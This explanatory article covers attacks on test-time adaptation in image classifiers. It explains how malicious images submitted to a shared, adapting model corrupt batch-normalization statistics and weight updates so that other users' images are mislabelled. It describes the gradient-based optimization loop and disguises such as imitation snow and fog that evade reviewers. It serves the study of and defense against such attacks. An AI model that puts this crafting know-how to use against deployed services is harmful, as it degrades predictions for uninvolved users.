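# Malicious Test Data as an Attack on Test-Time Adaptation

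## How a deployed model learns from its users' inputs

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a family of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use, based only on the unlabeled inputs that users submit. Researchers have developed it mostly for image classifiers, which lose accuracy when users' images look different from the training images. Adaptation recovers much of that loss. But when many people send images to one adapting model, each person's images help determine how it classifies everyone else's. Someone who can only submit images can therefore change the predictions that other people receive. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) built a working attack of this kind, the Distribution Invading Attack, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, which they believed was the first study of the risk.

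### Distribution shift and the case for adapting

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving model that was trained on photographs of clear weather and now has to work in fog or snow. The classes are the same, since a car in fog is still a car, but the pixels are different. Any such mismatch between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Test-time adaptation (TTA) mostly deals with covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A model under covariate shift makes more mistakes, often with high confidence.

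*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons why it may not be practical to collect foggy photographs, label them and retrain the model. Whoever runs the model may never have received the training data, because the developer withheld it for privacy or profit, or because it was too large to send. Processing that data again may take too much computation. The model also has to handle the fog before anyone can photograph and label it. TTA instead uses the stream of incoming images, which the operator already has.

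### What happens when a batch arrives

Large prediction services often process images in groups. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* that graphics processors and similar chips run more efficiently when they process hundreds or thousands of inputs together, so a service that receives thousands of inputs a second collects them into batches. In the milliseconds before the predictions have to go out, the software can measure what the inputs in a batch have in common. In a public service, those inputs may come from people with no connection to one another.

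What the software measures is the batch-normalization statistics. A convolutional image network turns an image into many channels, each of them a grid of numbers (activations) that record how strongly some feature appears at each place in the image. Many networks contain batch-normalization layers, which put every channel on a common scale. For channel $c$, with $N$ images in the batch and a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, the mean and variance are

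$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w} z_{nchw}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}\left(z_{nchw}-\mu_c\right)^2,$$

and the layer then rescales each activation:

$$z'_{nchw} = \gamma_c\,\frac{z_{nchw}-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_c .$$

Here $z$ is the activation that enters the layer, $z'$ is the activation that leaves it, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma_c$ and the shift $\beta_c$ are weights that the network learned in training.

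An ordinary deployed model uses fixed values of $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$, taken from a running average saved from training, instead of computing them from the incoming batch. As Nado and colleagues observe, this keeps each prediction independent of the rest of the batch. Under distribution shift, the fixed values no longer match the data. Fog or noise pushes activations outside their training range, normalizing with the old mean and variance fails to bring them back, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

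Nado and colleagues proposed recomputing the two statistics on every test batch. They called this prediction-time batch normalization, and later papers on attacks call it TeBN. It requires changing one line of code, needs no labels and leaves the weights unchanged. In a small network, they found that the recomputed statistics brought activations on corrupted images much closer to the range seen on training images than the fixed statistics did.

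TENT, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps this step and adds learning. Without labels there is no ordinary training loss to minimize, so TENT minimizes the entropy of the model's own predictions, which is a measure of how uncertain they are. If $p(k \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$ for image $x_i$, the loss on a batch $B$ is

$$L_{\text{ent}}(B) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} p(k \mid x_i)\,\log p(k \mid x_i).$$

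With two classes, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.33, and complete certainty has zero. A gradient step that lowers this loss makes the model's predictions more confident. TENT takes one such step per batch and changes only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights. It leaves the rest fixed because when Wang and colleagues let all the weights change, the adapted model never beat the unadapted one.

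The loss does not use the correct answers, so the reason to expect a more confident model to be more accurate is empirical. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images, confident predictions were right more often than uncertain ones, and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. This link does not always hold. When they took a model trained on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, its error rate started at 71.3%. TENT made the model more confident in these mostly wrong predictions, and the error rate rose to 79.8%.

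Pseudo-labeling is a close relative. It takes the model's most probable class for each image, $\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k p(k \mid x_i)$, and applies the ordinary classification loss as if that class were correct:

$$L_{\text{PL}}(B) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i).$$

Soft pseudo-labelling uses the model's full set of predicted probabilities as the label instead of the single top class, and other variants change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Training on a wrong pseudo-label still reinforces the model's mistake.

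Whichever loss the operator picks, the update has the same form. Write $\phi$ for the scales and shifts, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $B_t$ for the batch at step $t$. Then

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi} L(B_t;\phi_{t-1}),$$

and the next batch starts from $\phi_t$.

Implementations differ in whether they predict or update first. By default, TENT predicts first, which saves a second pass through the network. Its gradient step therefore affects only later batches. Wu and colleagues' algorithm updates first, so an image can affect the rest of its batch through the weights as well as through the statistics.

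### Why predictions stop being independent

A fixed model computes $\hat{y}_i = f(x_i;\theta_0)$, where the weights and statistics in $\theta_0$ never change. No other image appears in the formula. Under TENT in its default order the prediction becomes

$$\hat{y}_i = f\left(x_i;\ \mu(B_t),\ \sigma^2(B_t),\ \phi_{t-1}\right).$$

The statistics depend on every image in the current batch. The weights $\phi_{t-1}$ depend on every earlier batch since the operator last reset the model. An image can therefore affect other people's predictions immediately, through the shared statistics, and later, through the weights.

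When images share normalization statistics, changing one image can affect the others. Suppose that a channel has one activation per image and that a batch of three images gives the values 1, 2 and 3. The mean is 2, so the second image normalizes to 0 (before scale and shift). If the third image is replaced with one that gives 9, the mean rises to 4 and the standard deviation from 0.82 to 3.56. The second image, though unchanged, now normalizes to −0.56, and this difference carries through to later layers. The 26-layer network that Wu and colleagues used for most of their small-image experiments has 28 batch-normalization layers, and the disturbance can grow at each of them.

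Weight updates that persist between batches affect later predictions even when nobody is attacking. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, fed a model 256 batches, cycling through six kinds of image corruption without a reset. Images with Gaussian noise came up twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. TeBN, which carries nothing forward from one batch to the next, had an accuracy of 72.46% both times. TENT's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% because the batches it had already processed changed how it classified later images.

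Longer runs can have the opposite result. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error rate can pass 50% after ten rounds through a full set of 15 corruptions, as wrong predictions feed into the next updates. Ten rounds are about 7,500 batches of 200 images, so the two findings do not conflict. An attacker who uses this route is therefore targeting a process that can fail even without an attack.

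An operator can stop one batch from influencing the next by restoring the original weights after every batch, which researchers call episodic adaptation. Images in the same batch still share statistics, so stopping that influence too requires adapting to a single image and then resetting. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) does this, so no other user's image affects the prediction. It makes several altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions over the copies, takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average, predicts, and resets before the next image. If the network has batch normalization, the method also blends statistics from the image itself, weighted 1/17, with the training statistics, weighted 16/17.

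Wu and colleagues exclude single-image methods from their study because these methods adapt to each image independently. They add that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch. Single-image methods also require a gradient step and several passes through the network for every image.

### The attacker, the other users and the operator

*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setting, in which a model on a cloud server updates itself while both an attacker and ordinary users query it. The operator runs the server and chooses the adaptation method. Ordinary users send benign (unaltered) inputs and want correct labels. The attacker sends malicious inputs, which the server mixes with the rest. The attacker cannot alter other users' images, the original training data or the server's code, though studies differ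 on how much of the model and the batch the attacker can see. Nobody supplies correct labels during use, so the operator cannot directly detect a fall in accuracy.

The attacker may want one particular outcome, for instance that another user's photograph of a stop sign comes back as a speed limit. This is a targeted attack. Or the attacker may want to spoil the service for everybody, which is an indiscriminate attack. Wu and colleagues state both goals as optimization problems, and so do Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, a paper on defense. Let $\theta(B)$ stand for the model after it has adapted to batch $B$, and let $\ell$ be the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the stated label. In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the malicious inputs $B_{\text{mal}}$ to solve

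$$\min_{B_{\text{mal}}}\ \ell\left(f\left(x_{\text{target}};\,\theta(B_{\text{mal}}\cup B_{\text{ben}})\right),\ y_{\text{target}}\right),$$

where $B_{\text{ben}}$ contains the benign inputs, $x_{\text{target}}$ is one of them and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants for it. In an indiscriminate attack the problem is

$$\max_{B_{\text{mal}}}\ \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{benign}} \ell\left(f\left(x;\,\theta(B_{\text{mal}}\cup B_{\text{ben}})\right),\ y\right),$$

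where $y$ is the correct label of each benign input $x$.

The usual measure of a targeted attack is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the target the attacker's label. For an indiscriminate attack, it is the error rate on benign inputs. This error rate means little without the rate before the attack, because corrupted images cause many errors even without an attack.

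### How this differs from evasion and training-data poisoning

In both formulas, the malicious inputs appear only inside $\theta(\cdot)$, the adapted model, and not in $x$, the image being classified. In an evasion attack, the best-known attack on image classifiers, the model stays fixed and the attacker adds a small perturbation to the image itself. Wu and colleagues point out that users can protect themselves against evasion by keeping their images out of the attacker's reach. This precaution doesn't work against malicious inputs to an adapting model, because they make the model mislabel an image that the attacker hasn't altered.

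An attacker who poisons training data by adding altered examples can also make the finished model err on other people's clean images. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when an input carries a particular trigger. In principle, developers can defend against poisoning by taking their data from a reliable source and keeping it secure. An operator who uses TTA gives up that defense, because the model trains on whatever its users send. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, a 2026 paper on trigger-based attacks, describes this weakness as implicit trust in incoming data.

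A test-time attacker has easier access than someone who poisons a labeled training set, but less control. The poisoner may be able to attach false labels to the examples, while the test-time attacker supplies only an image, and the model uses its own prediction as the label.

### The benchmarks and the benefit at stake

Most experiments on these attacks use CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. These datasets go back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied computer-generated corruptions to the test images of standard datasets. The 15 types of corruption include random noise, blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, and each has five levels of severity, for a total of 75 conditions. Networks are supposed to be trained on clean images and exposed to the corruptions only in testing. CIFAR-10-C has 10,000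 small images per condition in ten classes, and CIFAR-100-C has the same number in 100 classes. ImageNet-C has 50,000 larger images per condition in 1,000 classes, but adaptation studies often use only 5,000 images per condition.

Error rates from different papers can seldom be compared directly. Wu and colleagues ran most of their attacks at severity 3, whereas the tables that Maharana and colleagues compiled use severity 5. The corruptions are also simpler than real conditions. According to the survey, the list of types is fixed, the severity stays constant throughout a test, and no new classes appear. Nado and colleagues found that TeBN seemed to help less under more natural shifts, so the gains on these benchmarks are probably larger than an operator would see in practice.

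Adaptation produces large gains on the benchmarks. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, TENT reduced the error rate from 43.5% to 18.6%. But adaptation can reduce accuracy when the corruption is mild. TENT lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on slightly brightened images, which the unadapted model already classified well, and each method they tested did worse than no adaptation in six or seven of the 75 conditions.

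At severity 5, TeBN alone gained 23.1 percentage points, compared with 24.9 for TENT. Most of the benefit therefore comes from recomputing the normalization statistics on each batch, which also makes one user's prediction depend on another user's image.

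## Attacks through normalization statistics shared within a batch

### One channel with ten malicious activations

Suppose a channel has one activation per image and a batch contains 200 images. The 190 benign images have activations with mean 0 and variance 1. The other 10 images come from an attacker, and each has an activation of 10. The batch mean is 100/200 = 0.5. The average of the squared activations is (190 + 1,000)/200 = 5.95, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves a variance of 5.7, or a standard deviation of 2.39.

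A benign image with an activation of 0.3 would normalize to 0.3 in a batch of only benign images. In this batch it normalizes to (0.3 − 0.5)/2.39, or about −0.08, so its sign changes. Most convolutional networks then pass normalized activations through a rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If we ignore the layer's learned scale and shift, the next layer receives 0 instead of 0.3. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, about 19% of them lie between 0 and 0.5, and all of these change sign too.

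The inflated variance also shrinks the differences between benign images in this channel by more than half, because their normalized activations have a standard deviation of 0.42 instead of 1.

If a share $r$ of the batch is malicious and every malicious activation equals $a$, the statistics become

$$\mu = ra, \qquad \sigma^2 = (1-r)\left(1 + ra^2\right).$$

Park and colleagues proved that a single malicious value can move the mean of a batch as far as the attacker likes. The normalized benign activations stay bounded, though, because the standard deviation grows with the mean. As the malicious activation $a$ increases, every benign activation approaches $-\sqrt{r/(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the malicious fraction of the batch. This limit is about −0.23 when 5% of the batch is malicious. Very large malicious activations therefore make the benign images nearly indistinguishable from one another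 in that channel.

That may be enough to spoil predictions in general, but an attacker who wants one particular wrong label needs finer control, with some channels pushed up, others pushed down and others left alone. Calculus gives the direction. Let $z_t$ be the activation of the image under attack, $z_j$ the activation of one malicious image, $N$ the number of images, and $\hat z$ an activation after normalization. Then

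$$\frac{\partial \hat z_t}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{1}{N\sigma}\left(1 + \hat z_t\,\hat z_j\right).$$

Wu and colleagues derive this expression for a single layer (their printed result has a minus sign inside the bracket, where differentiation gives a plus). The factor $1/N$ means one malicious image has little influence in a large batch, so the attacker needs more of them. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* gives the rest of the chain of derivatives, from the loss on the victim's image, through the shared mean and variance, to the pixels of the malicious image. An attacker who can compute that chain can adjust those pixels step by step to strengthen the attack.

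### How the disturbance grows with depth

An attacker controls pixels but can't directly control activations, so an activation of 10 among ordinary ones is hard to produce in the first layer and easier in deeper layers. Park and colleagues mapped the features of malicious and benign images at successive layers of a 26-layer network. In the early layers, which respond to simple properties such as edges, the malicious images lay among the benign ones because their pixels differed only slightly. In the deeper layers, the malicious images were outliers.

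The benign images drift as well. If only a linear operation separated two normalization layers, the later one would subtract any constant shift that the earlier one had added to all the images. The rectifier prevents this cancellation, because once it has replaced an activation of −0.08 with zero, no later layer can recover the 0.3. The next normalization layer therefore receives benign activations that are already wrong and rescales them with a mean and variance that again include the malicious images' activations.

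This growth is uneven across layers. Wu and colleagues compared the batch statistics of a 50-layer network with and without an attack at each of its 53 normalization layers, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one histogram's mass has to move to turn it into another. The distance stayed low through most of the network and jumped in the last few layers, most of all at layer 52. A disturbance that deep in the network has few layers left to cross before it affects the label.

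### The attack as two nested problems, and then as one

The Distribution Invading Attack of 2023 is the starting point for the attacks that followed. With $B = B_{\text{mal}} \cup B_{\text{ben}}$ for the whole batch and $L_{\text{attack}}$ for the attacker's loss, Wu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{B_{\text{mal}}}\ L_{\text{attack}}\left(f\left(\cdot\,;\ \mu(B),\ \sigma^2(B),\ \phi^*(B)\right)\right) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(B) = \arg\min_{\phi} L_{\text{TTA}}(B;\phi).$$

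This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization contains another. The server minimizes its adaptation loss $L_{\text{TTA}}$ over the scales and shifts $\phi$, and the attacker has to anticipate the outcome for every candidate set of malicious images. Most methods take a single gradient step instead of minimizing fully, but the attacker still has to differentiate through a gradient, which is slow and can give inconsistent results.

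Wu and colleagues assume that one small step hardly changes the weights, so they set $\phi^* \approx \phi$. This removes the inner optimization and leaves a single-level problem that still depends on $\mu(B)$ and $\sigma^2(B)$, which are averages the attacker can differentiate directly. For TeBN, which never changes the weights, $\phi^* = \phi$ exactly.

Against methods that update weights, the single-level attack succeeds about as often as the bilevel attack. Wu and colleagues tested both versions on five such methods. The success rates usually differed by less than one percentage point and never by more than 2.6, and neither version was consistently ahead. The bilevel version took about ten times as long to compute. The single-level attacker also doesn't need to know which adaptation method the server uses.

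The approximation gets worse when the weights move further. When Wu and colleagues raised the server's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 on ImageNet-C, with 5 malicious images in a batch of 200, the attack's success rate against TENT fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. Taking five gradient steps per batch instead of one lowered it to 58.1%. With 20 malicious images, the success rate stayed above 98% in both cases. The higher learning rate would also be a poor defense because it lowered accuracy on corrupted images by about four percentage points on average.

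Because of the shortcut, the attack works almost entirely through the statistics of the current batch. Su and colleagues later objected that its malicious images may be tailored to the predictions on that batch and have little effect on the weight updates that persist afterwards. The objection is fair, and the results below measure only the immediate damage to people who share a batch with the attacker.

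### The loop that produces the malicious images

To find the malicious images, Wu and colleagues use projected gradient descent, a standard tool for evasion attacks. The attacker starts with some images and a perturbation $\delta$ of zero, and repeats the following steps:

1. Add the current perturbation to the malicious images and combine them with the benign images into one batch.
2. Run the batch through a copy of the model, recomputing the mean and variance at every normalization layer.
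3. Calculate the attack loss from the predictions on the benign images.
4. Trace the gradient of that loss back to every pixel of the malicious images.
5. Move each of these pixels a small fixed distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip any value that leaves the permitted range.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(\delta - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L_{\text{attack}}\right)\right),$$

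where $\alpha$ is the distance and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1/255 of the pixel range and ran 500 steps, so a pixel had time to travel from black to white and most of the way back. In most experiments they clipped only to valid pixel values. The malicious images could then look like anything at all, including colored noise.

The attack's effect depends on the loss in step 3. Targeted and indiscriminate attacks use the cross-entropy losses given earlier, with the sign reversed for indiscriminate attacks so that the same descent makes predictions worse. Wu and colleagues illustrate the targeted attack in their conference slides with a photograph of a fish. The adapted model labels it correctly until malicious images enter the batch, and then labels it as a cat.

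A targeted attack can also spoil predictions for bystanders, which might alert the operator. The stealthy targeted attack adds a term for them:

$$L_{\text{stealthy}} = \ell\left(f(x_{\text{target}}),\ y_{\text{target}}\right) + \omega \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{other benign}} \ell\left(f(x),\ y\right).$$

Here $f$ is the adapted model and $y$ is a bystander's correct label. The weight $\omega$ sets how much success on the target the attacker will give up to keep the other predictions right.

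### Targeted attacks: design and results

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on all 15 corruption types at severity 3, in batches of 200 images. They used a 26-layer residual network for the two CIFAR datasets and a 50-layer one for ImageNet-C. The six adaptation methods were TeBN, TENT, the hard, soft and noise-tolerant forms of pseudo-labeling described earlier, and conjugate pseudo-labeling, which derives its labels from the network's original training loss. Without an attack, every method raised accuracy, by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and more than 12 on ImageNet-C.

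Each batch was one attempt to make the model give a particular wrong label to a randomly chosen benign image. There were 750 attempts on each CIFAR dataset and 375 on ImageNet-C. Except under TeBN, the weights carried over from one attempt to the next, so the attacker faced a slightly different model each time.

| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Success against TeBN | Success against TENT | Lowest success against any of the six methods |
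|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

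Even the lowest figures are far above chance. An unattacked model under TeBN misclassifies 10.7% of CIFAR-10-C images, so the probability that it gives an image a particular wrong label, picked at random beforehand, is about 1%.

The attack succeeds most often against TeBN in every row. This fits the single-level shortcut, under which the attacker's calculation is exact for TeBN and approximate for the other methods. Those methods' weight updates weaken the attack slightly but do not prevent it. Success rates on the CIFAR datasets were nearly identical when Wu and colleagues replaced projected gradient descent with a procedure that optimizes against an ensemble of models.

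They also attacked ETA, a simplified form of EATA, which updates the weights only on inputs it classifies as reliable. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time, more often than against TENT. A screened-out image doesn't affect the weight update, but it has already affected the mean and variance. On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 41.3% of the time with 5 malicious images, less often than against TENT, but 99.5% of the time with 20.

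The number of malicious images an attacker needs varies widely by dataset. Attacks on TeBN succeeded close to 100% of the time with 64 malicious images out of 200 on CIFAR-10-C, 32 on CIFAR-100-C and 16 on ImageNet-C. Wu and colleagues' results for each type of corruption suggest that one reason is how hard the images are to classify. With 5 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack on TeBN succeeded in 48% of attempts on brightened images, which the model classifies best, and in 96% on images with altered contrast. Success also rose with the severity of the corruption. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model being less confident about images that are hard to classify, so that a smaller disturbance is enough to change the label. The figures for individual corruptions are rough, since the 375 attempts were spread over 15 corruptions, with only 25 for each. The overall pattern is still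 a problem for operators, because severe corruption is the main reason to adapt and also makes the attack easier.

Park and colleagues reran the attack at severity 5 with the same networks and batch size. They report success rates against TeBN of 83.9% on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, 91.8% on CIFAR-100-C with 40, and 97.8% on ImageNet-C with 20. These rates confirm that the attack works, but they are slightly lower than those at severity 3, when they should be higher according to Wu and colleagues' trend. This may be because the attack was weaker. Park and colleagues used 100 optimization steps in their analysis of malicious images, a fifth of the original number.

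### The attacker's share of the batch

The attack's success depends mostly on the malicious share of the batch, as the formula for one channel suggests. Wu and colleagues kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. On CIFAR-10-C, success against TeBN stayed between 55% and 61%. On CIFAR-100-C, it was 75% in batches of 10 and 94% in batches of 200. On ImageNet-C, it was about 100% at every batch size, even in batches of 10, where a single malicious image determined the label of another user's photograph. Park and colleagues also found stable success rates on CIFAR-10-C, between 84% and 88% for batches of 16 to 200 with a malicious share of about 20%.

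Larger batches help against an attacker who can send only a fixed number of images, but they help little if the attacker sends a fixed share of the traffic.

Park and colleagues also tried the attack on semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image. Using TeBN, they applied a model trained on real street photographs to computer-generated street scenes. One of the three images in each batch was malicious. In 69.2% of attempts, the attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image to a chosen class. A third of a batch is a large share, but the result shows that the attack can also work on models that give more than one label per image.

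### Damage to everyone in the batch

For the indiscriminate attack on TeBN, Wu and colleagues report these error rates on benign images:

| Dataset | Malicious images out of 200 | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 10.7% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 34.5% | 58.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 47.8% | 79.0% |

TENT did only slightly better. Its error on ImageNet-C rose from 45.5% to 75.0% with 20 malicious images. Conjugate pseudo-labeling was the most resistant method on ImageNet-C, with an error rate of 65.3% under the same attack.

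Under this attack, a model that adapts can become less accurate than one that doesn't. In a separate set of measurements, Wu and colleagues found that the ImageNet network with its fixed training statistics had an accuracy of 39.8%, or an error rate of about 60%. Under TeBN, 5 malicious images in a batch of 200 raised the error rate to 57.4%, 10 raised it to 67.2% and 20 to 79.0%. The attacker therefore cancels the entire benefit of adaptation by controlling somewhere between 2.5% and 5% of the batch. If the attacker controls more than that, the operator would have done better to keep the fixed model, whose error rate would stay at about 60% under this attack.

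Park and colleagues reran the experiments at severity 5 and got similar results for TeBN. Its error rate rose from 14.9% to 31.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 81.5% on ImageNet-C, with the same numbers of malicious images.

A targeted attacker can avoid this general damage with a fairly small loss of attack success. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and TeBN, Wu and colleagues found that the stealthy loss with $\omega = 0.1$ limited the drop in accuracy on the other benign images to about two percentage points. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time on all three network designs they tested, though its success rate fell most on the wide residual network.

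### Network design and training

Those three designs were the 26-layer residual network, a wide residual network with 28 layers, and VGG-19, an older and simpler architecture. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR-10-C, attacks on TeBN succeeded in 92.8%, 93.7% and 79.1% of attempts, respectively. The networks have 28, 25 and 16 batch-normalization layers, and Wu and colleagues initially thought that each layer gives the attacker another opportunity.

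Their fuller results fit the hypothesis less well. With only 10 malicious images, VGG-19 was the most vulnerable of the three, at 41.7%, compared with 25.9% for the 26-layer network and 16.3% for the wide one. They therefore limited the hypothesis to cases with enough malicious images. Even so, it rests on three networks that differ in many other ways, such as width and the connections between layers. A proper test would vary the number of normalization layers in one design and hold the rest constant.

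Stronger data augmentation in training helped a little. AugMix and DeepAugment train a network on heavily altered copies of its images to make it more accurate on corrupted ones. On ImageNet-C with 5 malicious images, the attack's success rate against TeBN fell from 80.8% to 72.5% with AugMix and to 67.2% with DeepAugment. With 10 malicious images, it was still 98.4% with AugMix and 96.0% with DeepAugment. Robustness to natural corruption evidently adds little protection against deliberate changes to a network's normalization statistics.

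### Malicious images that look ordinary

For their main results, Wu and colleagues allowed malicious images that any human reviewer would notice. A server could reject such images, so they also tested two ways to make them less noticeable.

A perturbation budget limits the attacker to changing each pixel of an ordinary corrupted image by at most $\epsilon$. With 5 malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack was about as effective under a budget of 32/255 as with no limit. At 8/255, roughly 3% of the pixel range, the altered images are nearly indistinguishable from the originals, but the attack is weaker. The attacker can compensate by using more malicious images. At this budget, success came close to 100% with 32 malicious images (16% of the batch), compared with 16 images when there was no limit.

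The other disguise imitates the corruption already in the batch. If the benign photographs show snow, the attacker adds many small artificial snowflakes at random positions to clean photographs, then optimizes the flakes' intensity and direction with the same attack loss. For fog, the attacker optimizes an algorithm that generates random fog textures. A reviewer would not find a snowy photograph odd among other snowy photographs. The changes to individual pixels can be large, so a filter designed to detect small, noise-like perturbations could miss them.

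With 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C, optimized snow succeeded in 64% of attempts against TeBN and 68% against TENT, while fog succeeded in 84% and 76%. The same number of unconstrained images succeeded every time. The disguise can therefore work, but its success rate is uncertain. Each corruption was tested on only 25 batches, so the 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%.

### What the attacker has to know

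These success rates depend on a well-informed attacker. Wu and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's weights just before the server adapts to the batch. Under TENT or pseudo-labeling, those weights change with every batch, so a copy of the original model isn't enough. The attacker can also read, but not alter, every benign image in the batch. Wu and colleagues suggest that a malicious insider might have this access. The attacker doesn't need the training data or access to the training process and, in the single-level version, doesn't need to know which adaptation method the server uses.

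The indiscriminate attack also needs the correct labels of the benign images, because its loss measures how far the model's predictions are from those labels. The stealthy targeted attack needs the correct labels of the bystanders' images. An insider who could read the whole batch would still have only the model's predictions to use as labels, and some of them would be wrong. The plain targeted attack doesn't need correct labels, because the attacker chooses the label.

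An attacker who tailors malicious images to a particular batch also needs time to see the batch, run 500 forward and backward passes through the network, and insert the resulting images before the server makes its predictions. A service that collects and answers batches within milliseconds doesn't allow enough time for this. The full attack is more plausible when the operator processes stored images in bulk.

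Wu and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. In one test, the attacker couldn't see the other users' images and used training images with similar noise as stand-ins. With 5 malicious images, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 64% against TeBN and from 92% to 52% against TENT. With 10, it was 100% against TeBN and 92% against TENT. The malicious images evidently don't have to fit the exact contents of the batch if there are enough of them. But the stand-ins came from the training set, which the main threat model assumes the attacker can't access, and the attacker still knew the model's current weights.

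In a harder test, the server also assigned images to batches at random, so the attacker couldn't know which batch would contain the target or how many malicious images would land beside it. Wu and colleagues made all the malicious images identical, so it didn't matter which ones joined the target, and spread them through the whole test set. With an average of 5 per batch, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against TeBN and 44% against TENT. With an average of 10, the rates were the same as without random assignment. The attacker can also prepare these images in advance, which removes much of the time pressure. But for malicious images to make up 5% of the target's batch on average, the attacker has to supply 5% of all the images the server processes.

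Wu and colleagues proposed countermeasures in the same paper, including blending training and test statistics, but described the problem as unresolved. Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) tested that paper's assumptions about the attacker in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* and found that the indiscriminate attack becomes weak when the attacker lacks the correct labels.

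## Attacks that accumulate through repeated weight updates

### Why the damage outlasts the batch

TeBN carries nothing forward, so an attack on shared statistics ends with the batch. Under TENT and similar methods the damage can last, because each gradient step starts from weights that earlier inputs have already moved. After $T$ batches, the scales and shifts are

$$\phi_T = \phi_0 - \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\phi} L(B_t;\phi_{t-1}).$$

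The sum of the weight updates includes every past gradient, and no term removes an old one. If an attacker contributes to the third batch, the fourth and all later batches start from the shifted weights. Benign inputs may later push the weights back, but only if their gradients happen to point that way.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) works out how old errors fade in a much simpler case, where a model with one weight learns from labeled, noisy measurements and a penalty keeps each new weight near the previous one. With $w^*$ for the correct weight and a penalty of constant strength, the error after step $t$ is

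$$w_t - w^* = c\,(w_{t-1}-w^*) + (1-c)(\varepsilon_t+\eta_t),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, $\eta_t$ is the attacker's shift, and $c$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. With $c = 0.9$, a single shift of 10 adds an error of 1, and ten clean steps reduce it to 0.35. An attacker who repeats the same shift at every step eventually drives the average error all the way to that shift, however small the steps are. Raising $c$ weakens a short attack, but it also slows the correction of any error that is already there. TTA lacks even the correct labels that pull this toy model back.

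Park and colleagues ran the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C in two ways, with 40 malicious images per batch of 200. In the first, the model adapted only to benign batches until the attacker struck a single batch. In the second, every batch contained malicious images. TENT's error rate on benign images was 28.1% in the first case and 35.7% in the second, a rise of 7.6 percentage points. TeBN's error rate rose 4.3 points, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and accumulated damage can't explain that rise because TeBN carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Accumulated damage therefore probably accounts for only about 3 points of TENT's rise. SAR's error rate rose 3.7 points, less than TeBN's.

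Targeted attacks hardly accumulated. Their success rate against TENT was 72.4% in the first case and 74.2% in the second. One likely reason is that each batch had its own target and wrong label, so successive updates had no common direction. The attacker had also optimized the malicious images for their effect on the current batch, not on the weights.

### Which inputs move an entropy-minimizing model most

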